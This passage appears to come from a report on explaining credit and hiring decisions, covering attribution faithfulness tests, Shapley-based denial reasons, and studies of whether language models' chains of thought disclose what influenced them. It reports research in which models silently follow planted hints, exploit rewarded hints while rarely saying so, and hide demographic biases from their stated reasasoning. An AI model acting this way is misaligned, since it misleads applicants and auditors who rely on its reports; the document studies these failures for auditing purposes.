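- **Aggregation:** how the tester combines the results into one number, for example by averaging them.

They rewrote eight published tests in these terms. Some reward an explanation if the contributions it assigns to features predict how the score will change. Others reward it if the score changes when the tester disturbs the named features. The rest reward it if the named features are enough to keep the score high, or if disturbing all the other features leaves the score unchanged.

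Shanklin and colleagues built a model to prove that common tests can rank explanations in opposite orders. The model has four inputs, each either present or absent, and its score is 20 when all four are present. Removing only the first input lowers the score by 12, and removing only the second, third or fourth lowers it by 3, 2 or 1, respectively. But the inputs also interact. The score is 1 when only the first and second are present, 7 with only the second and third, and 6 with only the third and fourth.

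Three explanations of the score of 20 were compared using three measures. Infidelity is the average squared error when an explanation's contributions are used to predict how removing each input changes the score. Sufficiency is how much the score falls when only the two inputs with the largest contributions are kept. Comprehensiveness is how much it falls when those two are removed.

| Top two inputs in the explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
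|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| Second and third | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation scores best on each test. The explanation that perfectly predicts the effect of removing one input does worst on the other two tests, because the two inputs it identifies do almost nothing without the rest. The model isn't especially strange, since adding an input never lowers its score. The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but it doesn't show how often they happen with real models.

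Shanklin and colleagues argue that better measurement wouldn't remove the disagreement between these tests, because the tests would still define different quantities. For example, a list of two inputs might mean "the score depends on these" or "these are enough to produce the score," and a tester has to know which claim to check. Their argument seems right for the three tests in the table, which involve no measurement error. Poor measurement may still be a problem for other tests, since a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which Shanklin and colleagues quote, concluded that some "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios."

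Retraining a model can also change the result of a faithfulness test. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) describes a language model trained to predict which human rights an applicant to the European Court of Human Rights had claimed were violated. Training with an added penalty meant to reduce stereotypes left accuracy and fairness about the same, but SHAP explanations did worse on sufficiency for all five random seeds. A penalty based on randomly matched word pairs had the same effect. So a company that tested its explanations on last year's model can't assume they are as faithful for this year's, even if the model's performance hasn't changed.

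### A bank's method for choosing reasons

Shanklin and colleagues applied their analysis to the Wells Fargo procedure, for which the bank later filed a patent application. They proved that choosing the factors with the largest Shapley contributions is equivalent to maximizing the score on a particular faithfulness test. The test replaces various groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values and measures how far the estimated risk falls. A notice scores higher if the risk falls more when the replaced group includes more of the factors the notice names.

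They then asked whether the purpose of a denial notice justifies this test. They concluded that the notice should compare the applicant with a reference profile close to the approval threshold, because it has to explain why the applicant didn't qualify. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows this, but their example used a profile with a 1.6% probability of default, far below the 25% cutoff.

Shapley values' treatment of interactions is harder to justify. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high utilization raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only together. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 each to credit history and utilization, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting utilization alone would reduce the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either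 factor in the notice. If the credit bureau had recorded utilization wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

The lender could instead rank factors by how the result changes when it changes each one alone. But this fails for the applicant with both a recent bankruptcy and high debts, because changing either one alone makes no difference. Shapley values would at least attribute the result equally to both. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a rule that handles both cases, and the law doesn't supply one, so even a lender that calculates every number correctly has to decide what makes a reason "principal."

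### Sanity checks and unknown shortcuts

Any explanation of a model's prediction should depend on what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested this by replacing an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, which destroys what the classifier has learned. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. But maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant, stayed much the same and resembled the output of a simple edge detector. A developer who saw a neat outline of a horse in such a map could have concluded that the classifier had learned the shape of horses, even though random weights would have produced a similar outline.

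Yona and Greenfeld replied in 2021 that the choice of image tasks had confounded the test, so some of the results might reflect those tasks more than flaws in the methods. Passing the test isn't strong evidence in any case, because it shows that an explanation responds to the model's weights but not that it responds correctly.

Developers need to find shortcuts that they don't already suspect, and a 2022 study led by Adebayo came closer to testing this. The researchers trained models to rely on artificial signals in images and checked whether explanations would reveal them. The methods were ineffective when the user didn't know what to look for, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes suggested that a model relied on such a signal when it did not.

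Attributions can expose an unknown shortcut. Attribution maps helped Lapuschkin and colleagues find the airplane padding, but these maps show locations, and the padding was in a particular place. A blur affects the whole background, and a map that highlights the background doesn't show whether the model responds to its color, its sharpness or the objects in it. Similarly, a highlighted sentence in a résumé might matter because it describes relevant experience or because it sounds like the screening model's own writing.

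### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). Their theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference output. It is linear if, roughly, when a model is the sum of separate parts, each feature's contribution to the model is the sum of its contributions to those parts.

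The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a fairly flexible class, such as neural networks. Under these assumptions, the attributions can be no better than random guessing for some questions about the model's behavior, such as whether a small increase in an input would raise the output or whether the model relies on a spurious feature.

The model in the utilization example scores 1 at 10% utilization, 4 at 20% and 3 at 30%. Suppose a second model's score rises steadily from 1 at 10% to 3 at 30%. For an applicant at 30% and a reference at 10%, any complete method must give utilization a contribution of +2 in both models, because it is the only input and the scores differ by 2. But the +2 doesn't show whether a small increase in utilization would raise or lower the applicant's score, since it would lower the score in the first model and raise it in the second.

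The +2 could still be right under the theorem, and a developer could still find out how the model behaves by running it at 29% and 31%. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise conclude that once a developer has defined the question, running the model repeatedly can work better than a more complex attribution method.

Knowing more about the model also helps. If a developer forces the score to rise or stay level as an input increases, the first model in the example is impossible. Nair and colleagues imposed such constraints on six of their ten inputs and argued that credit models should generally have them where experts expect a consistent direction. They didn't constrain utilization, and their trained network's response to the share of heavily used credit cards changed direction. Even with the constraint, a positive contribution wouldn't show that a small change in the input would affect the score,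 because the score could be flat near the applicant's value.

### Tests on credit models

Attribution methods do better when the inputs are a table of numbers and the question is narrow. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports the most extensive public test of the tools that lenders can buy. FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford evaluated products from seven companies, along with open-source tools. They used real credit records from 2009 to 2017 and models that ranged from a simple logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs.

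For each refused applicant, a tool listed the inputs most responsible. The researchers changed those inputs in the applicant's favor and measured how far the predicted probability of default fell. They compared this with the effect of changing randomly chosen inputs or inputs closely correlated with the listed ones. They also checked whether the model tended to refuse other applicants with similar values for the listed inputs. Some tools did well on these tests, even for the complex models. Others did no better than choosing inputs at random, so a lender that buys an explanation tool may still be unable to identify its reasons for a refusal.

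The tools that did well also tended to agree with each other. Most of their remaining disagreements about complex models disappeared when the researchers grouped related inputs. For example, one tool might name 30-day late mortgage payments and another 60-day late payments, but both would fall under "mortgage delinquency." This suggests that the disagreements Krishna and colleagues found may be less serious for lenders that report broad factors, although broad factors tell the applicant less.

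Blattner and colleagues had no independent record of the true reasons, so they could show that a tool beat the alternatives but not that it found the most important inputs. Their main test scored tools on whether changing the inputs they named lowered the predicted risk, which is only one possible meaning of a faithful explanation. Because the data provider had hidden the inputs' full descriptions, they also couldn't test whether a lender would translate the results into accurate wording on a notice.

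### How far accurate attributions go

Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation allows the trained model's reasons to be compared with those from the true formula, because they wrote the formula that determined each person's risk. With only six groups of inputs, their software could run all 64 combinations for each reference and calculate the Shapley values exactly. When they kept the references fixed, the main reason calculated from the trained model matched the one calculated from the true formula for 93.2% of refused applicants. The figure was between 91.8% and 94.2% in all five repetitions.

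The simulation is good evidence that attributions can be accurate and repeatable for tabular data. With the same weights, inputs, groups and references, anyone can redo the calculation and get the same contributions. A common worry about Shapley values is that they require running the model on hybrids of two people's records, which may not resemble any real applicant. In the simulation, the model's typical error was only slightly larger on hybrids (0.24 to 0.27) than on ordinary records (0.20 to 0.23). But the simulation used a very accurate model and 100,000 training records, so a lender would need to check its own model.

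A lender in this position could support a claim such as "Compared with these 50 people who barely passed, late payments contributed most to your lower score." If it retrains the model, it has to recalculate the contributions, because Caraker and colleagues found that a new random seed can change which input ranks first. The claim also describes the model rather than what makes someone a good borrower. In Sudjianto and Burakov's table, a credit history of more than 24 years raised the applicant's estimated risk by 0.40. This attribution was correct because they had written the formula so that a short history reduces risk for people who use much of their credit.

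The claim also doesn't show what the model detected in an input. In that table, revolving credit includes the applicant's balance, credit limit and utilization, so a large contribution doesn't show which of these mattered. A correct attribution to a postcode doesn't show whether the postcode is a proxy for race. FinRegLab describes a model whose three most important internal features all depend on the applicant's total debt, number of credit cards and credit score. Even if an attribution method correctly gave total debt the largest share, the lender would not know what pattern the model had found in it.

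## Can a language model report what its decision was based on?

Language models' explanations of their decisions leave out influences often enough that a company can't rely on them without testing them. Asking a model for an explanation seems easier than using attribution to find out what it responded to. If an employer asks why a model rejected an applicant, the answer might be, "The role requires five years of experience and the candidate has two." That may well be the reason, but something the answer leaves out could also have influenced the decision.

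A language model writes an explanation the way it writes any other text, by predicting one word after another. Its training data contains many explanations of hiring and lending decisions, so it could write a plausible reason for a refusal from the application alone. Nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the computation that produced the decision. Researchers at Anthropic, for example, found that a model described the schoolbook method of addition when it had actually used a different one.

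A model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, can affect the answer because the model takes that text as input. Reasons written after a decision can't have affected it, so most research on whether models report their reasons looks at the chain of thought.

### Testing an explanation

To test an explanation, an experimenter changes one factor in the input, sees whether the decision changes, and checks whether the explanation mentions that factor. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes two loan applications that were identical except for one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Both discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, which was described as too serious a problem to overcome in the rejection but as outweighed by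 the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval.

Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, so an applicant who saw only the rejection would have no reason to doubt it. But a model's answers can vary from run to run, so a difference within a single pair could be a coincidence. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore tested 2,500 applications. If religion made no difference, about as many decisions would flip in one direction as in the other. Instead, the approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for the minority-religion versions, so about 93 more decisions (0.037 × 2,500) flipped in their favor than against them. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses where the decision flipped.

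### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues established this kind of test for chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the answer options in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, often followed these cues to wrong answers and wrote arguments for them. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported these wrong answers, and one mentioned the cue.

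Those models had no special training in reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two that did, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers asked both models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion, an answer key hidden in the question's metadata, or a note that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged using the hint. Claude's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

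Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where following an incorrect hint earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hints almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases. Training that rewards only the final answer can therefore teach a model to use a feature without teaching it to report it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Among the 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer, the acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another, with no strong relationship to model size. It also depended on the hint:

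| What the hint told the model | Chains of thought that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% |

The models most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules, and least often acknowledged pressure to be consistent or to agree with an expert. In hiring, a model might see a previous recruiter's rating before it gives its own, and the rating could influence it without being acknowledged.

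These percentages depend heavily on how the explanations are judged. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), one AI judge found that 69.7% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, while a combination of keyword rules and other AI judges found 82.6%. Young argues from such differences that faithfulness is not an objective property with a single value for each model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost double Chen and colleagues' figure, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments.

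The final answer, which is what an applicant would see, is often less informative than the chain of thought. Young searched the reasoning and the final answers for words related to the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. A company that copies the final explanation into a notice and discards the reasoning may lose the only written evidence that a factor influenced the decision.

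### Do newer models do better?

There is no clear sign that newer models leave out fewer influences when they explain their decisions. Some follow planted hints less often, but that is a separate improvement from disclosing the hints they do follow. Anthropic reported that hint tests no longer worked on several Claude models because the models had largely stopped using the hints.

Redwood Research's *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work* checked this on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that all of them still followed hints. The newer Claude models followed incorrect hints less often than the ones Chen and colleagues had tested, but still at rates well above zero. OpenAI's models got worse at disclosing hints. GPT-5 acknowledged them fairly often, while the GPT-5.6 models rarely did and followed incorrect hints at some of the highest rates of any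 model tested.

OpenAI, Google and, for its latest models, Anthropic show users only a summary of the chain of thought, so the missing acknowledgments could be in the unpublished text. An outside auditor would face the same problem. The study's author also couldn't reproduce Chen and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1. Using an older Claude model as the judge gave a figure close to theirs, but a newer one rated the same texts as much more faithful. The author estimated that there was about an 85% chance that all the study's basic conclusions are right.

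All thirty models acknowledged a hint less often when it pointed to the correct answer than when it pointed to a wrong one. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and still 19 points after the researchers removed questions that the model sometimes answered correctly without help. So an influence that pushes a model toward a defensible answer may be especially hard to find in its reasoning.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, also found large differences among recent models. They measured how often a model followed a simple hint to a wrong answer without acknowledging the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that answer with no hint. The result was 38 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 3 for GPT-OSS-120B. The models that followed hints most often weren't the ones that most often failed to acknowledge them, so a developer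 would need to measure both rates.

In a company's system, the information that influences a model's answer is more likely to be implicit in a file than stated in the question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's outlook, such as liberal or conservative, and asked for a view on a related issue. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and was either in the user's message or in the output of a document retrieval tool. All 15 models were less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer when they had to infer the user's outlook from raw material, and also when the evidence came from the tool.

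If F is the share of answers that follow the preference, and A is the share of those whose reasoning discloses this, then the undisclosed share of all answers is F × (1 − A). For example, if F is 50% and A is 60%, the undisclosed share is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. In Gema and colleagues' test, the undisclosed share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for evidence that came through the tool. Résumé screeners typically work from raw, retrieved documents of this kind.

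Gema and colleagues also instructed the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap in silent influence between the tool and the user's message narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because silent influence from the user's message rose. An employer therefore can't get complete explanations from a model just by asking for them.

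### Influences nobody planted

Prompts rarely contain planted hints, so these tests may not represent ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) avoided hints by using 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. A model that answers "no" to both contradicts itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this for a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it compared their hemispheres and correctly answered "no". When asked the reverse, it usually answered "no" again and gave the explanation that "south of" is not meaningful for places so far apart.

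Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's inconsistency persisted over repeated runs and matched its general leaning toward "yes" or "no" on that type of question. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a chain of thought. Some of the contradictions might involve no rationalizing, because changing the order of the names might lead a model to recall different facts. But in some pairs, the model kept the facts the same for one version and altered them for the other. The researchers could also partly predict the leaning from the model's internal activations before the reasoning began.

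The reversed questions detect only contradictions, so Claude's 0.04% does not show that its explanations mention everything that influenced its answers. A résumé screener that always preferred polished writing would be consistent, but its explanations might never mention writing style. In Chen and colleagues' test, the same model acknowledged hints only 25% of the time.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* looks for unmentioned influences on a model's decisions. An AI model reads about 30 applications and suggests concepts that might matter, such as gender or tone. Another model then writes two versions of each application, one with the concept and one without. The software reports an unmentioned influence if the concept shifts decisions in a consistent direction and the explanations mention it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flips. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models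 on hiring, loan and university admission decisions.

In hiring, five of the seven models favored women without citing gender, mostly by about 3 to 5 percentage points, and five favored candidates with names associated with Black Americans. One favored applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't ask for it. For loans, two models favored applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Keita and colleagues found the opposite gender bias in salary estimates, where models favored men, so a developer can't assume that a bias found in one task will apply to another.

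The researchers tested the method by instructing a model to apply certain biases and keep them out of its reasoning. The software detected 85% of these biases. It is less reliable at identifying exactly which feature is responsible, because a rewritten application may differ in more than the intended concept. A separate check for such side effects removed 42% of the suggested concepts, but some flawed ones probably remained.

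Mentioning a factor also isn't the same as relying on it. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote about applicants' demographics far more than the other models, mentioning one race-related concept in 67.5% of its initial responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But in loan decisions it often called such details irrelevant. The software counts this as a mention, so it could miss a case where the "irrelevant" detail did change the decision.

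A company could ask the model whether race or gender affected its decision. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked two models to make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, in 520 scenarios that stated the person's race and gender. They also ran each scenario without those details to get the model's actual "blind" decision. For GPT-4.1, including the details changed the log-odds of a "yes" by an average of 3.85 in either direction, which is equivalent to multiplying or dividing the odds by about 47.

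When the model was then asked to estimate what it would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender, its answers were even further from the blind decisions, with an average distance of 9.24. The average distance also rose for the other model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, from 1.34 to 5.46. The instruction did reduce some of the systematic differences between groups, but neither model accurately reported what it would have done, which was found by deleting the details and running the model again.

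### Incomplete or false?

Some researchers think the hint experiments make explanations look worse than they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's computation involves many parallel processes, so any account in words has to leave things out. An explanation that omits the hint may only be incomplete. The 2026 version reports that allowing more attempts and longer reasoning raised the rate of mentioning a hint to as high as 90% in some settings. It also reports that a hint can affect the answer through the chain of thought without being mentioned there.

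*Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* suggests how this might happen. The sentences in a chain of thought help the model complete its task, and the model may leave out the hint because mentioning it doesn't help. But the hint could still slightly influence each step, for example by making the model more likely to write an argument for the hinted answer. That argument would then help produce the answer, not just justify it afterward.

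The loan application could be a case of this. The sentence about religion may have changed how much weight the model gave the debt ratio, and the ratio then led to the rejection. Lowering the debts might also have led to approval, so "debts too high" could be a true reason. Whether the omission matters depends on what the lender states. A notice of principal reasons doesn't have to list every small influence. But if the lender writes "our model does not consider religion" because religion never comes up in the explanations, the statement is false. Similarly, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found cases in ordinary use where the chain of thought gave no false cause but omitted important parts of the decision.

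### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each word it produces. To solve a longer problem, it can write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does on paper for long division. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* recommends treating a chain of thought as this kind of scratchpad, not as a story about the model's thinking. If the model can't get the answer without the scratchpad, the steps that produced the answer should be visible there.

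Dhoot and colleagues tested this by comparing simple hints with hints that were harder to use. A simple hint might give the answer as "B," while a harder one might give a formula the model has to evaluate to find the letter. Eleven models silently followed simple hints more often than chance would explain. With the harder hints, silent following fell close to chance for most of them. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed the harder hints often, but it almost always wrote about doing so.

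The result doesn't show exactly why silent following fell. Models may have been unable to work out the hint silently, or less willing to follow it after writing out the calculation. Difficulty also varies between models. Most needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but written steps raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 percentage points. More capable models may therefore be able to do more without writing it down. Even a long chain of thought can include text that doesn't contribute to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

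For a loan, this suggests that some parts of a model's explanation deserve more trust than others. If the model must add up six debts and compare the total with a monthly income, the calculation will probably appear in its reasoning, where a reviewer can check it. Reacting to a name, a dialect or a polished sentence takes no calculation, so any of these can affect the decision without appearing in the text. Many of the features that matter most under disclosure and discrimination rules are of this second kind.

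### Evidence that models can describe themselves

Language models have some ability to report what they have learned. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers create a preference in the model themselves, so they know the correct answer.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options such as apartments or vacations according to randomly generated weights. One set might give natural light twice the weight of quiet surroundings. The models were shown only examples of choices and had to learn the weights from them. When the researchers asked how much each attribute mattered, the reported weights correlated at roughly 0.5 with the ones the models had learned to use. Training the models on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to roughly 0.75, and the improvement carried over to decisions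 outside that training.

This is better evidence for self-report than a plausible explanation would be, because a model couldn't work out random weights by guessing which attributes people usually care about. But a correlation of 0.75 means the reports account for only about 56% of the variation in the weights (0.75²), so a model could still put the main factors in the wrong order. The researchers had also already named the attributes, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could report a shortcut nobody had thought to name.

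In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested whether a model can predict things about itself that an outsider can't learn from its behavior. They trained one model on records of its own behavior to predict features of its answers to hypothetical questions, then trained a second model on the same records to predict the first model's answers. Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly nearly half the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted it correctly about a third of the time. The models seemed to have some access to information about themselves that wasn't in the records. However, the advantage appeared only on simple tasks, such as predicting one feature of a short answer.

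Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested models that had no special training in self-report. The researchers recorded the pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, but it almost never reported a concept when the researchers hadn't added one. This suggests that some of its reports depended on its internal state.

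In another experiment in the study, the researchers inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When the researchers also added the matching concept to the model's earlier internal activity, it more often said it had meant to write the word and gave a reason. This suggests that the model's answer drew on its earlier internal state, and shows that such a report can be wrong when that state is misleading. Neither experiment tested whether a model can say why it refused a loan.

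### Comparison with people

People also give reasons that don't match what influenced them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and almost all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behavior with common ideas about what usually causes it. In support, they reported that observers who guessed at the reasons gave much the same explanations as the participants.

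Critics have disputed how broadly this applies. Smith and Miller (1978) pointed out that many of the experiments compared groups who had received different treatment. Participants who saw only one version couldn't know how the other group behaved, so failing to report the difference didn't show a lack of insight into their own thinking. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can accurately report what they are paying attention to during a task, and that errors arise mostly when they are asked afterward why they did it. Newell and Shanks (2014) questioned the stockings example. If shoppers looked from left to right and preferred the latest pair unless an earlier one was better, they would often choose the pair on the right. They would have been correct to say they chose by comparing quality, because position would have mattered only by determining the order in which they looked.

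Newell and Shanks's objection resembles the defense of the loan explanation that the debt ratio was a real reason and religion affected how the model judged it. Ericsson and Simon's distinction also has a rough parallel in language models, whose reasoning is more valuable when written before the answer. But a person's commentary during a task reports what they are aware of, and there's no comparable reason to think a chain of thought contains everything a model is processing.

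Nobody expects a loan officer to list every influence on a decision, and requiring that of a model would set a standard no person could meet. Some people conclude that the law should accept a model's imperfect reasons because it already accepts imperfect human ones, but the law doesn't simply take people's word for their reasons. When a loan officer decides by judgment, the commentary on Regulation B requires the stated reasons to relate to factors the officer actually reviewed. In US employment cases, a worker can argue that the employer's stated reason is a pretext. Under the approach the Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), evidence that the employer treated similar people differently can help prove pretext.

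Companies can also test models in ways they can't test people. A loan officer can't forget an applicant's religion, but a company can rerun a model without that information, as Christian and Mazor point out. Comparing the two results shows whether the applicant's religion made a difference in that case. The same model may also handle every application a lender receives, so one unmentioned preference can affect far more people than one officer's would. Both are reasons to expect more checking of a model's explanations than of a person's.

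As with shortcuts in images, though, a tester has to think of a factor before removing it. Even the software in *Biases in the Blind Spot* can only find influences that a model suggests.

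## Can examining a model's internals settle the question?

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for features in the numbers it computes, without first guessing which factor to remove from an application. This can show that a feature affects an output, even when the model's own explanation never mentions it. But in a large network, no current method can show that nothing else affects the output. Inspection can therefore support individual entries in a list of criteria, but not the claim that the list is complete.

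Having the weights doesn't make them readable. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic describes the strategies that its models learn as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers." For each word or part of a word, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. The main ways of studying activations support different claims:

| Method | What the researcher does | Claim it can support |
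|---|---|---|
| Probe | Predicts a property from the activations | The information is present |
| Patching or ablation | Replaces or removes part of the activations | Changing this internal state changes the output |
| Sparse autoencoder | Splits the activations into parts and names them | Some part responds to this pattern |
| Attribution graph | Estimates how the named parts affect each other | The output came about by this route |

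### Probes

A researcher could build a probe to test whether a résumé screener represents seniority. They could run 1,000 résumés labeled by seniority through the screener and record the activations at one layer. They could then fit a formula that predicts seniority from the activations for 800 of the résumés, and check its predictions on the other 200.

The simplest formula compares averages. Suppose each list of activations has only two numbers, which average (5, 2) for senior applicants and (1, 2) for junior ones. Only the first average differs between the groups, so the probe can classify applicants as senior when their first number is above 3. In a real model, the lists have thousands of numbers, and the probe usually uses a weighted combination of them, which researchers call a direction.

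A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, as Huang and Chang found with their shape-counting model.

A probe can miss information that the activations contain. A probe that only computes a weighted sum of activations can't detect a property that holds when exactly one of two activations is high. A more flexible probe could detect it, but might also calculate things that the model never calculates. If the activations encode every word of a résumé, a powerful enough probe could work out the applicant's seniority even if the model doesn't.

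### Patching and ablation

Researchers have to change an internal state to find out whether a model uses it. Huang and Chang's method, activation patching, replaces some activations with those from a different input. Ablation removes part of the activations.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a similar replacement on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is," and it answered "Austin." The prompt doesn't mention Texas, but the researchers found internal features that seemed to represent it. When they suppressed those features and switched on the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento." This is strong evidence that the model's answer depended on a representation of the state.

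Interventions can also make a feature look more important than it is. To remove part of the activations, researchers have to replace it with something else, and an unusual value can disrupt the whole model. Accuracy may then fall because of that disruption, not because the feature is gone. Some effects also appear only when researchers push a feature far beyond its normal range, as Lindsey and colleagues had to do in several experiments on when the model declines to answer. Like Fuentes and Mueller's hiring test, such results don't show how much the feature matters in ordinary use. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, describe a related dispute over whether some interventions activate normally dormant pathways.

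Ablation can also miss a feature the model uses, just as changing one input at a time missed both the bankruptcy and the high debts. If a network calculates an applicant's experience in two places and uses the larger result, deleting only one result leaves the score unchanged when the two are equal.

### Race and gender in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) edited the internals of language models making hiring decisions, where disclosure and discrimination rules both matter. They took 111 real résumés from IT workers and varied the names and pronouns to suggest Black or White, male or female candidates. The models then decided whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

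When the prompts contained little else, the instructions worked. In four open-weight models from the Gemma and Mistral families, the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates was about 2 percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location, and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

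These gaps favored Black candidates over White ones. The models also favored women over men, though generally by less. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. In the three commercial models, the racial gap disappeared when the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer. It returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap across all the tests was 12 points.

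This may be partly because the realistic prompts made the models more selective. With the simple prompts, the open-weight models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates, which left few close enough to the borderline for a name to change the decision. With the realistic prompts, they accepted 40% to 83%. An employer that tests a screener on easy decisions could therefore miss a bias that appears when the screener has to reject more people.

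Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' written reasoning in the biased conditions. Karvonen and Marks looked most closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity. In one example, the model recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams" because her skills from government and military work would transfer to the job. It rejected "Todd Baker," who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military.

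Karvonen and Marks then changed the open-weight models' activations. Using a separate set of short, artificial decision scenarios, they found a direction that distinguished the racial groups and another that distinguished men from women. While a model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the groups along each direction. For one direction, the edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

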